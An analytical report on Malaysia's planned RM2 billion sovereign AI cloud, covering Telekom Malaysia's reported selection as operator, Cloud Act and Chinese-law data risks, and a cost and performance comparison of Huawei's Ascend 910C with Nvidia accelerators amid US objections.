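Officials have since given the cloud several purposes. Anwar said on 2 October that it would support government services and digital development. After the budget, Sinar Daily's *MCMC to build RM2 billion 'sovereign AI cloud'* (2025) reported that it would also help local industries. On 12 October Fahmi described it much more narrowly, as a system to protect strategic data, particularly information covered by the Official Secrets Act, according to The Vibes' *MCMC expedite sovereign AI cloud rollout to bolster data security* (2025). Five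 days later MyDIGITAL, an agency under the Ministry of Digital, included the cloud in the "backbone of national AI capability" in *Budget 2026* (2025).

On 28 April 2026, Anwar said people were confused about the cloud. He said it was "confined to issues we consider within the scope of national security" and that Google, Microsoft and Amazon could still build their own, according to Bernama's *Foreign Tech Companies Must Provide Training For Local Talent*. By 2 July he had widened its scope again to cover "critical security and personal data", as quoted in Bernama's *Malaysia Needs Sovereign Cloud To Safeguard Critical Security And Personal Data* (2026).

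Adding personal data could change the design considerably. A cloud for classified files might serve a limited number of officials from an isolated network. A cloud that held citizens' records would probably have to connect to clinics, schools and tax offices across the country, so it would need more capacity and be harder to isolate. The government can't sensibly decide how many accelerators to order until it chooses between the two.

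### Who pays and who owns the cloud

The RM2 billion is public money, but it may not come from the federal treasury. In the budget speech, Anwar listed RM10.8 billion of investment by federal statutory bodies and finance-ministry companies separately from the RM81 billion of federal development spending. MCMC is a statutory body with its own income from the telecoms industry. Anwar also said it was allocating RM210 million to a disaster warning system, which sounds like spending from its own funds. The cloud is probably statutory-body investment too. If MCMC spent the whole RM2 billion in 2026, that would be nearly a fifth of the RM10.8 billion. Anwar did not give a spending period or say whether the sum covers electricity and staff as well as buildings and machines.

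Ownership is even less clear. The Vibes reported that MCMC would lead the work under the guidance of the National Security Council, the Ministry of Digital and the government's digital department, but that does not settle who would own the servers. MCMC could own them and pay TM to run them, or TM could buy them and charge the government for using them. If the cloud uses Huawei's chips and TM owns the servers, TM would place the order and bear most of the legal risk under American export rules. If MCMC bought the chips, Washington would be in a dispute with the Malaysian state, because MCMC is a government regulator.

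### How Telekom Malaysia was selected

TM's selection is known only from unnamed people, who told Bloomberg that the government had chosen it as the "key operator" after a public tender, according to the article in Deccan Chronicle. The article does not give the date of the decision, the price, the contract length or the names of other bidders. TM, the Prime Minister's Office and the Ministry of Digital did not respond to Bloomberg. The decision presumably came between the October 2025 budget and Bloomberg's report on 7 September 2026.

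There seems to be no published tender notice or award, which is strange for a public tender. The government might have restricted the documents because the cloud will hold classified data, or it might have picked TM but not yet signed a contract. The second explanation fits how TM handled an earlier deal. In June 2023, TM announced that a subsidiary had signed a RM4.9 billion concession to run the government's secure telecoms network until the end of 2032, according to The Star's *TM unit inks agreement for the execution of MyGov\*Net 2.0 concession* (2023). TM does not seem to have made a similar announcement about the sovereign AI cloud.

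The lack of documents is also awkward for Anwar, who used the budget speech to promote a procurement law that he said would limit the finance minister's powers and put the minister under a tribunal's oversight. Keeping the cloud's security design secret is easy to defend, but withholding who bid and what the government will pay is much harder to justify.

TM was still an unsurprising choice. Because its secure network connects more than 10,000 government premises, as well as Malaysian embassies abroad, much of the data meant for the cloud probably travels over TM's lines already.

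### TM's equipment and the choice of chip

TM depends on Huawei's technology in its cloud and on Nvidia's chips in its AI computing service. It sells a cloud called Cloud Alpha Edge, hosted entirely in Malaysia, and separately rents out accelerators (TM, 2025). Bloomberg does not say whether Cloud Alpha Edge is the part that uses Huawei's technology. In a July 2026 presentation to public bodies, TM offered a complete package, from phone lines and data centres to applications, "all secured within a sovereign framework" (TM, 2026).

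The government's choice of operator can narrow the choice of chip before bidding for chips begins. TM would have good reason to extend the cloud it already runs instead of building a new one, because its staff know how to maintain that cloud and it has support contracts with the suppliers. Huawei makes accelerators, servers, network equipment and cloud software, so it could offer to add Ascend to a Huawei-based cloud at a single price. Nvidia mostly sells its accelerators through server makers, so TM or a contractor would have to connect another company's servers to the existing cloud and make the software work together. That work is routine, but its cost would count against Nvidia when bids are later compared.

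TM's Nvidia service, by contrast, favours Nvidia, because TM already has engineers who can run Nvidia's accelerators and customers whose software depends on them. TM's existing equipment therefore gives both Huawei and Nvidia an advantage over a newcomer such as AMD, and does not by itself explain why Malaysia would lean towards Huawei.

The form of the contract could matter more than the equipment, because if the government buys a finished service, TM chooses the accelerators and may never put them out to public tender. Bloomberg reported that Anwar's administration was encouraging local telecoms companies to propose broader AI frameworks with foreign partners. Under that approach, the operator's proposal includes the foreign supplier, and the government compares whole packages. The government could keep its options open by buying the accelerators separately or by requiring software that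 runs on more than one make. The choice was still open in September 2026, when the government was discussing another tender in which Nvidia could compete more directly.

Bloomberg's sources said some American officials were frustrated that US companies had not had enough chance to compete. This complaint is weak for US cloud companies, since the programme exists to keep certain data away from them. It is stronger for Nvidia and AMD, since the Cloud Act argument does not rule out their chips, yet they had little to bid for because the tender was for an operator.

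### What the Cloud Act allows

The Cloud Act settled a dispute over whether an American warrant could cover emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. It applies to any data in the possession, custody or control of a provider within US jurisdiction. Investigators still need legal authority, such as a warrant from a judge, and normally have to specify whose data they want. The provider can challenge the demand in court.

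Anwar has described the law as far broader than this. In July 2026 he said President Trump had given companies established in the US "the right to penetrate and get all the data" from countries where they invest. The Act gives American authorities powers and companies an obligation, but it does not authorise anyone to collect a whole country's data. In April he had sounded more resigned, asking students, "how does one argue with President Trump?"

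He exaggerated, but the underlying concern is reasonable. A single valid demand for a Malaysian minister's files would be serious, and an American court can forbid the provider to tell the customer about it, so Malaysia might never find out. Most governments would find that unacceptable for military and intelligence material, whichever foreign country had that power.

Encryption helps only partly. If a ministry keeps the only keys to its files, a cloud company can hand over only scrambled data. But an AI model usually needs readable data, so the files must be decrypted on the machines that run the model. Some recent accelerators can shield data from the operator while they process it, but the customer then has to trust the chipmaker's design. The choice of operator therefore matters more for an AI cloud than for a store of encrypted files.

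*Owning the future* (2025), from the Kuala Lumpur think tank ISIS Malaysia, argues for the cloud on different grounds, that Malaysia could lose access to services altogether. It notes that American technology firms reportedly reconsidered serving the International Criminal Court after Washington threatened sanctions. Malaysia has no such dispute with the US, but one could arise during the life of a data centre. This is arguably a better reason for a sovereign cloud than the Cloud Act, because suddenly losing its computing services would harm a ministry more than having to hand over a few files.

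### American chips in a Malaysian data centre

Using a Malaysian operator avoids most of the Cloud Act problem, but may not avoid all of it. The legal test is jurisdiction rather than nationality, and an American court can have jurisdiction over a foreign company that does enough business in the US. Even then, investigators would find it much harder to enforce a demand against TM in Malaysia than against Microsoft in Washington state.

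The brand of AI chip has almost no effect on this, because a chipmaker normally has no customer data to hand over. The table compares four arrangements.

| Operator | Accelerators | Cloud Act reaches the data? | Main remaining foreign risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud company | Nvidia | Yes | Washington could also restrict the service |
| TM | Nvidia | Not because of the chips | Washington could block new chips, parts or updates |
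| TM | Huawei | Not because of the chips | Huawei's access for maintenance, and US penalties for using Ascend |
| Huawei | Huawei | Generally not | Chinese authorities could press the operator for data |

An American supplier could still hold some of the customer's data if it runs a management service that collects information from the servers, or if its engineers log in remotely to fix faults. The Cloud Act could then apply to that data. TM can avoid this by running the management software itself and refusing remote access, as it should with any foreign supplier.

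TM evidently sees no contradiction in a sovereign service with American hardware. Its wholesale arm, TM Global, has announced a "Sovereign GPU-as-a-Service", and Bloomberg says TM's AI computing service uses Nvidia's chips. MCMC is also open to American companies. On 9 July 2026 it and the National Cyber Security Agency signed a memorandum with IBM on sovereign AI and quantum computing, according to IBM (2026). The memorandum does not make IBM a supplier to the cloud, but IBM is as subject to the Cloud Act as Microsoft, and MCMC signed with it a week after Anwar had complained about that law.

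### The risks of Chinese hardware

If TM bought Huawei's chips, Malaysia would also have to worry about Chinese law. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. Huawei has said that it would refuse to spy on customers, but a Chinese company has little prospect of defeating such an order in a Chinese court, whereas American law gives a provider a realistic chance to contest a demand. However, Huawei would be supplying equipment for TM to run, so it might have no data to surrender, and Beijing would first need it to gain access to the machines.

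A supplier could gain that access through maintenance. Accelerators need regular updates to their drivers and firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, and the supplier could hide malicious code in an update. Its engineers could also copy data while repairing a server. Getting data out of an accelerator on an isolated network would be difficult, so the danger is greater if Huawei also supplies the network equipment and the software that manages the cloud. TM already uses Huawei's technology in its cloud, and for the most sensitive data, that may deserve more attention than the accelerators.

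Inspection can reduce the risk but is unlikely to remove it. Britain set up a centre in 2010 to examine Huawei's telecoms equipment, with access to the company's code. In 2019 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance that the risks were manageable in the long term. It found poor engineering, which British officials did not attribute to the Chinese state but which any country's hackers can exploit. Malaysia's cyber security agency would probably struggle to do better with a more complicated product.

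The type of data makes this more serious. Malaysia and China have overlapping claims in the South China Sea, so Beijing has an obvious interest in Malaysian military plans. Malaysia also has a defence arrangement with Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore. Britain and Australia have excluded Huawei from their 5G networks, and they might share less information with Malaysia if it processed that information on Huawei's machines. American officials have raised a similar concern about intelligence from foreign governments, according to Bloomberg's sources. Those officials have a commercial interest in the outcome, but Malaysia has reason to consider the concern regardless.

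Anwar has not applied his Cloud Act argument to Chinese law in his reported remarks about the cloud. He could have done so on 27 April 2026, when he opened Huawei's AI laboratory in Kuala Lumpur with MCMC's chairman in the audience. He thanked Huawei for "showing confidence in Malaysia" and said the country would not give up decisions about "how our data is governed", according to Bernama's *Malaysia Seeks To Build AI Capabilities, Compete Globally* (2026). He may well have meant this as a condition for Huawei as well as for American companies, but the terms of TM's maintenance contracts would be better evidence of that than a speech.

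As a compromise, TM could keep military and intelligence data on isolated machines with strict limits on every foreign supplier, and use cheaper Chinese accelerators for less sensitive jobs such as translating public documents. This would lower the security risk, but TM would have to run two kinds of accelerator and would still face the legal risk of using Ascend.

### Independence from foreign technology

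Anwar's broader aim is for Malaysia to make technology as well as use it. He said in the budget speech that Malaysians had to become creators, and he told Huawei's guests in April that the country would not remain "merely a user" of AI. The next day he told a university audience that every university should have an AI unit or faculty, "so that we do not just become users but also leaders". In June he launched an action plan that continues the "AI Nation" aim to 2030, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Digital 2030 Launched* (2026).

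The accelerators will do little for this ambition, because Malaysia will import them whichever country makes them. ISIS Malaysia takes a more practical view of sovereignty, as having choices and keeping control of decisions without having to make everything at home. It notes that Malaysian data centres still depend heavily on foreign engineering and imported hardware, and suggests using government contracts to require local assembly, research and staff. The RM2 billion gives MCMC the bargaining power to ask TM and its suppliers for these things, though no such condition seems to have been made public.

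ISIS Malaysia also proposes using the cloud to run ILMU, a language model that the Malaysian company YTL developed with Universiti Malaya to understand Malay and local dialects. Anwar praised ILMU in the budget speech, and running it on the cloud would give the project a real Malaysian component. But YTL is a partner of Nvidia, and its engineers probably built the model with Nvidia's tools. They might have to spend months adapting it before it could run on Huawei's Ascend chips.

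## The evaluation of Huawei chips reported in September 2026

On 7 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was "seriously evaluating" Huawei's accelerators as the backbone of the sovereign AI cloud. It cited people familiar with the matter who were not authorized to speak publicly, according to the article in Deccan Chronicle. They identified the chip as the Ascend 910C and said it was unclear how many Malaysia would buy. No Malaysian official has confirmed any of this on the record, nor has Huawei or TM, the cloud's reported operator.

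Bloomberg's opening sentence made a stronger claim, describing Malaysia as "leaning toward" Huawei. That implies a preference, but a buyer can seriously evaluate a product and still reject it. Bloomberg explicitly attributed only the evaluation to its sources, so it is safer to say that Malaysia was evaluating the chips.

Other outlets repeated the story without adding sources of their own, so the number of articles is no evidence that it is true. The Next Web's *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports* stated, "Nothing is signed," and noted that the outlet had not verified the report independently. Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, wrote that no one had announced a decision on the supplier. The Prime Minister's Office, the Ministry of Digital and Huawei did not answer Bloomberg's questions. Their silence does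 not confirm the report, but the government could easily have denied it if it were false.

One person familiar with conversations inside Anwar's administration told Bloomberg that the government regarded the decision as purely commercial. The Next Web disagreed, writing that the reason was "data, not price". But concern about data would explain choosing a Malaysian operator, not a particular chip. If the government was leaning towards Huawei, price and availability are more likely reasons.

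### The 910C compared with Nvidia's accelerators

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public account of the 910C. Engineers from Huawei and the Chinese start-up SiliconFlow, who have an interest in selling the chip, wrote the paper. The 910C consists of two processors in one package, with 128 gigabytes of fast memory. The table compares it with two Nvidia accelerators that Malaysian companies could buy without an American licence in September 2026. The figures for those two are Nvidia's own specifications.

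| | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with 16-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | 752 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 128 | 141 | 180 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.2 | 4.8 | 8 |
| Power, with a share of the surrounding system (kilowatts) | About 1.5 | About 1.3 | About 1.8 |
| Speed per kilowatt (trillion operations per second) | About 520 | About 780 | About 1,260 |

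The 910C has about three-quarters of the H200's speed and a third of the B200's. Nvidia had also begun selling the B200's successor, the B300, which has 288 gigabytes of memory. Bloomberg's statement that Huawei trails "by a wide margin" is fair for Nvidia's recent products, but the 910C is reasonably close to the H200, which Nvidia released in 2024.

When a model is answering questions, how fast the chip reads its memory often matters more than how fast it calculates. For each token (a word or part of a word) it produces for a single user, the chip has to read all the weights it uses. If a model has 70 billion weights stored at one byte each, a 910C takes about 22 milliseconds to read all 70 gigabytes, so it can produce at most about 46 tokens per second. The limit is about 69 for an H200 and 114 for a B200. Serving many users at once raises the total output, because the chip can read the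 weights once and use them for several answers.

All these rates are faster than people read, so one user might not notice the difference, but it would affect how many users the operator could serve with each machine. Memory capacity is less of a problem for Huawei. A server with eight 910Cs has 1,024 gigabytes of memory, enough for DeepSeek's R1 model, whose 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes in the same format.

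Zuo and colleagues also tested the 910C running DeepSeek-R1. It produced 1,943 tokens per second per accelerator across many simultaneous requests. DeepSeek had reported about 1,850 for its own service on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China. The comparison favors Huawei because DeepSeek's figure came from a working service with fluctuating demand, while Huawei's came from a tuned test. The result still suggests that the 910C can run large models efficiently when good engineers adapt the software to it.

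TM would need such engineers or would have to pay for Huawei's. Training models on Ascend chips is harder than running them. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, run into persistent problems and gone back to Nvidia for training, while still using Ascend for inference. A government cloud that mostly summarises documents and answers officials' questions would do far more inference than training, so the 910C is probably good enough for it.

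The 910C uses a lot of electricity, though. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that a system of 384 910Cs draws about 559 kilowatts. That estimate includes the network joining the accelerators, while the Nvidia figures in the table are for single servers without an outside network, so the comparison slightly favors Nvidia. Even so, a B200 does more than twice as much work per kilowatt as a 910C.

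### Supply and the Ascend 950

Huawei's ability to deliver seems to have improved since 2025. It planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the previous year's output, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress a much lower figure in June 2025, when he said Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had reason to play down the competition, and Huawei's figure for 2026 was only a target. If Kessler was right and Huawei met its target, output would have tripled in 2026.

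Chinese customers also want these chips. The Next Web reported that DeepSeek was planning a large Huawei order for a new data centre. Malaysia could probably still get what it needed, because even 12,000 accelerators would be only 2% of the planned output, and Huawei would have a strong reason to prioritise its first foreign government customer.

A shortage of memory could delay deliveries of Huawei's AI chips. In December 2024, the US restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast type used in AI accelerators. SemiAnalysis later identified this memory as the main limit on Ascend production. Semafor reports that the worldwide memory shortage could last through 2030. A buyer would therefore need to know how many finished accelerators Huawei could deliver and when, as well as how many processors it could make.

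Malaysia was reportedly not considering the newer Ascend 950, which Bloomberg said was still in limited production. According to plans Huawei published in September 2025, the first version of the 950 would have memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, half that of the 910C, because Huawei designed it mainly for reading users' prompts and for recommendation systems. A second version, due at the end of 2026, would reach 4 terabytes per second and suit the cloud better. Both versions can work directly with more compact number formats that the 910C lacks.

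TM therefore had reason to choose the 910C if it wanted machines quickly, but to wait if it wanted them to stay useful for longer. Huawei might be offering discounts partly to sell the 910C before its successors arrive in volume, although the company hasn't said so.

### What RM2 billion could buy

No one has published the price Huawei offered Malaysia. Semafor attributes the appeal of Huawei's chips to "steep discounts" but gives no figures, so any estimate has to start from older prices in other markets.

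The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Huawei was charging about US$8.2 million for a system with 384 of its 910C accelerators. Huawei sells a system of this size as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which Wang mentions in connection with the Malaysian evaluation. The reported price is about US$21,000 per accelerator, including the network, which is close to the US$20,000 implied by Skyvast's budget. Dealers advertised servers with eight B200s for about US$500,000 in 2025, or about US$62,500 per accelerator.

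The programme's budget was worth US$494 million in September 2026. The next table assumes that half of it is spent on accelerators and their servers, and the rest on buildings, storage, software and staff. The 30% discount is only an illustration.

| Purchase for US$247 million | Accelerators | Equivalent eight-accelerator servers | Total speed (quadrillion operations per second) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
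| 910C at the 2025 price | 11,600 | 1,450 | 8,700 | 17 megawatts |
| 910C at a 30% discount | 16,500 | 2,070 | 12,400 | 24 megawatts |
| B200 at the 2025 price | 3,950 | 490 | 8,900 | 7 megawatts |

At 2025 prices, Malaysia would get almost exactly the same computing speed from either company for the same money. It would get about three times as many accelerators from Huawei, but each would be about a third as fast. The commercial case for the 910C therefore depends heavily on the discount.

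Higher electricity costs would offset part of any discount. The 910C system draws about 1.1 kilowatts more for each quadrillion operations per second. At an assumed price of 12 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about US$6,000 over five years at full power, compared with about US$28,000 for the hardware. Huawei would have to cut its price by about a fifth just to cover this. TM would also have to pay for adapting software, but that cost is harder to estimate because no one has said which programs the ministries will use.

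A memory shortage should raise Huawei's costs more than Nvidia's, because a 910C contains more than twice as much memory as a B200 for each unit of computing speed. If Huawei can still offer steep discounts, it may have bought its memory before prices rose, or it may be accepting a lower profit to win a foreign government as a customer. Nvidia's prices may also have risen considerably since 2025, because customers have few alternatives for the most demanding work. Price quotations from both companies in 2026 would be much better evidence than these calculations.

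Huawei could plausibly have made the cheaper offer, especially for inference. But by buying a chip named in the American warning, TM would risk its supply of American technology, and a commercially minded board would have to take that into account. A "purely commercial" decision that included this risk would be less favourable to Huawei than a simple comparison of bids.

### Washington's security objection

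According to Bloomberg's sources, American officials had told their Malaysian counterparts that they worried about Huawei's equipment handling intelligence, including sensitive information from foreign governments. Countries that share intelligence usually set conditions on who may see it and where the recipient may keep it.

US officials do not seem to have published evidence that Ascend accelerators have sent data to China. They are more concerned about the access that updates and repairs would give a supplier over several years.

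A State Department spokesperson made a broader argument on the record, telling Bloomberg that "untrusted suppliers can be manipulated, disrupted or controlled by authoritarian regimes". The spokesperson did not name China or Huawei. Disruption is a different problem from spying. Beijing could order Huawei to withhold spare parts or updates during a dispute, which would harm a ministry that relied on the cloud even if no data had leaked. Malaysia could make the same complaint about Washington's power over Nvidia's exports, so this part of the argument does not clearly favour American chips.

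American officials also wanted to sell US technology. One told Bloomberg that it was unmatched and that promoting exports of American AI was a top priority. The administration was preparing packages of AI hardware, software and applications for developing countries, possibly with government financing. This interest in sales gives Malaysia reason to ask for specific evidence and for a solution other than buying American products.

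Malaysia could offer one by keeping foreign intelligence on separate equipment, and a foreign government could check the separation fairly easily. But this would weaken the case for the cloud, which was supposed to protect military and intelligence material.

Huawei's other work for the Malaysian government makes separation harder. In July 2026 the company signed a memorandum with the National Cyber Security Agency, part of the National Security Council. According to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Inks Deal for Crypto Tools and Infrastructure Build-out with Malaysian Government* (2026), the two would share intelligence, do joint research and work together on cryptographic tools for the state, and Anwar attended the signing. "Intelligence" may well mean technical information about cyberattacks rather than spies' reports. But the agency would be an obvious choice to inspect any Ascend system, and American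 officials could reasonably doubt the independence of an inspector that was also Huawei's research partner.

The same agency had signed a memorandum with IBM (2026) that month, so its agreement with Huawei doesn't show that it favoured Chinese suppliers. It seems to have wanted technical help from both Chinese and American companies.

### The complaint about the tender and a possible second one

Some of Trump's officials felt that American companies had too little chance to compete in the tender that TM won. According to Bloomberg's sources, Anwar's government was discussing another tender that would let "the likes of Nvidia" compete more directly. Kannan also names AMD, which would be a sensible addition because its accelerators have a lot of memory and a third bidder would make it harder for either of the others to overcharge. Bloomberg's wording does not establish that Malaysia would invite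 AMD, and no tender document had been published that could settle this.

It is also unclear whether the second tender would cover only the accelerators, with TM still running the cloud, or reopen the whole contract. Replacing only the accelerators would answer the complaint and keep the data under Malaysian control. Reopening the whole contract would be strange if TM had already won, and the losing bidders from the first round would probably ask why the government was holding another tender.

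The evaluation's criteria could decide which chips win. If officials compared only the purchase price, Huawei's discounts would count heavily. If they compared the cost over five years, including electricity and software, Nvidia would do better. They could also test the chips on the ministries' own work, such as translating or summarising several thousand documents in Malay, and compare the cost of each finished job. This would be much more informative than the speeds manufacturers state, and it would give the government a solid defence against accusations of political favouritism.

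If Huawei won a fair tender, US companies could no longer complain that they had no chance to compete. But American officials would still worry about intelligence on Huawei's machines, and BIS's warning would still apply. The US government would then have to explain why it had wanted a competition that Huawei was not allowed to win. Malaysia could avoid this by excluding chips that carry a risk of American penalties, but that would mean accepting the US position before bidding began.

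The government might also have wanted a second tender to get a better price. Huawei's interest in a first foreign government customer gives Malaysia something to bargain with, and the US plan to finance exports could help American bidders respond. Anwar later said of foreign investors who wanted government help to protect their supply chains, "You want our help? Yes. You pay," according to The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026). He was not discussing the cloud, but the remark fits a government willing to make suppliers compete.

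An Nvidia bid for the TM contract would also depend on an American export licence, which has been required since November. A bidder might have to promise a delivery date before knowing whether BIS would approve the shipment. The government could make the contract conditional on a licence, but a long wait for approval would give Huawei another advantage.

### The planned visit to Washington

Bloomberg's sources said officials from Malaysia's National Security Council were due to travel to Washington later in September to discuss the issue. Neither government appears to have publicly confirmed that the visit took place, and there seems to be no public account of what the officials offered.

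The council was well suited to discussing how foreign intelligence would be handled. Its officials could explain which data would go on the cloud, propose keeping some of it elsewhere and find out what American agencies would accept. They were less suited to the other problems, which BIS and MITI handle. A promise between security officials would therefore give TM little legal protection unless BIS put something in writing.

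The visit is also weak evidence of which way Malaysia was leaning, because the government would have had reason to send the same delegation whatever its preference. If it had settled on Huawei, it would want to limit the damage to relations with Washington. If it was undecided, it would want to know the consequences of choosing Huawei. If it preferred Nvidia, it might use Huawei's offer to get better terms.

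### Egypt and the claim to be first

Bloomberg wrote that a Malaysian purchase would be the first known case of a foreign government officially choosing Chinese AI accelerators over American ones. Egypt is a test of that claim, because Huawei was competing to build an AI data centre for the Egyptian government and Trump's team was working on a counterbid. *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026) links to a Bloomberg report on the Egyptian contest dated 26 August 2026.

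The Next Web pointed out that Egypt had only a bid from Huawei in early September, so the bid did not contradict Bloomberg's claim. But Malaysia had not bought anything either, so Egypt could still sign a deal first.

The words "known" and "officially" also narrow Bloomberg's claim. It would still hold if a government had already bought Ascend accelerators in secret, or was using them through a private cloud company without having officially chosen them. The claim also excludes Chinese government bodies, which are not foreign customers for Huawei.

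The American counterbid in Egypt is more useful to Malaysia than who comes first, because it suggests that Washington will sometimes respond to Huawei with a competing offer as well as warnings. Malaysia may get less generous treatment, since it already has a large American-built data-centre industry and Washington has many other ways to influence it.

### From September to December 2026

The government's next natural occasion for an announcement was the 2027 budget, presented in October 2026. The Star's *Budget 2027* (2026) reported on 9 October that the budget set aside RM6 billion for research, development and commercialisation across ministries. Two days later, The Star's *Digital Ministry pushes AI nation goal under Budget 2027* (2026) described the Ministry of Digital's priorities as the digital ecosystem, local talent and the workforce. Neither the sum nor these priorities show who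 the supplier of the cloud's chips is. Parliament's lower house passed the budget on 27 November.

TM welcomed the budget's measures on AI, cloud services, cybersecurity and post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to resist future quantum computers), according to Telecompaper's *TM welcomes Malaysia's Budget 2027 measures to expand connectivity, digital infrastructure*. Telecompaper's summary does not mention a RM2 billion cloud contract, although a company that had just signed one would normally mention it in such a statement.

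Fahmi, the communications minister, made the clearest statement about the programme in a television interview on 14 October. He said the government was "in the process" of implementing the sovereign cloud, which would protect classified information from foreign policies and laws, according to Astro Awani's Malay-language report *Awan AI Berdaulat, Internet lebih luas pacu kedaulatan digital negara*. MCMC and his ministry would manage the cloud. In the report, Fahmi does not mention Huawei, deny Bloomberg's story or say when the cloud will open.

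Judging by his remarks, the government had probably not dropped the cloud after the September report. He also returned to the narrower purpose of protecting classified documents. If the cloud were smaller and held only those documents, Huawei's discounts would matter less and the security objection would be harder to answer.

In November and December, public discussion of chips moved to the new American export rule. Anwar told the South China Morning Post that China had raised no concerns about Malaysia's technology arrangements with Washington, The Straits Times reported. On 1 December he told Parliament that Malaysia had explained its position on the American restrictions to Trump, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, according to The Straits Times. The reports of these remarks do not mention Huawei's accelerators or the sovereign cloud.

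On 6 December Anwar said he had also raised the restrictions with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and might discuss them with Indonesia's president, The Straits Times reported. He argued that a common position among Southeast Asian countries would strengthen their case. A common position could help with licences for Nvidia's chips, but Singapore and Indonesia have no obvious reason to use their influence to defend a Malaysian purchase from Huawei.

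The latest official statement specifically about the cloud dates from 14 October 2026, and the latest on the wider talks with Washington dates from 6 December. By then there was no public sign of a second tender, a contract for Ascend chips, or a decision to reject them. No official appears to have publicly denied that the evaluation took place.

The government had most likely not decided. TM is a listed company that must announce contracts large enough to affect its share price, so it would struggle to keep an order of this size secret for long. A smaller trial, or a purchase by another public body, would be easier to miss. The government could also have privately chosen Nvidia and be waiting for a licence, but it would then have had good reason to tell Washington and little reason to hide the choice from others.
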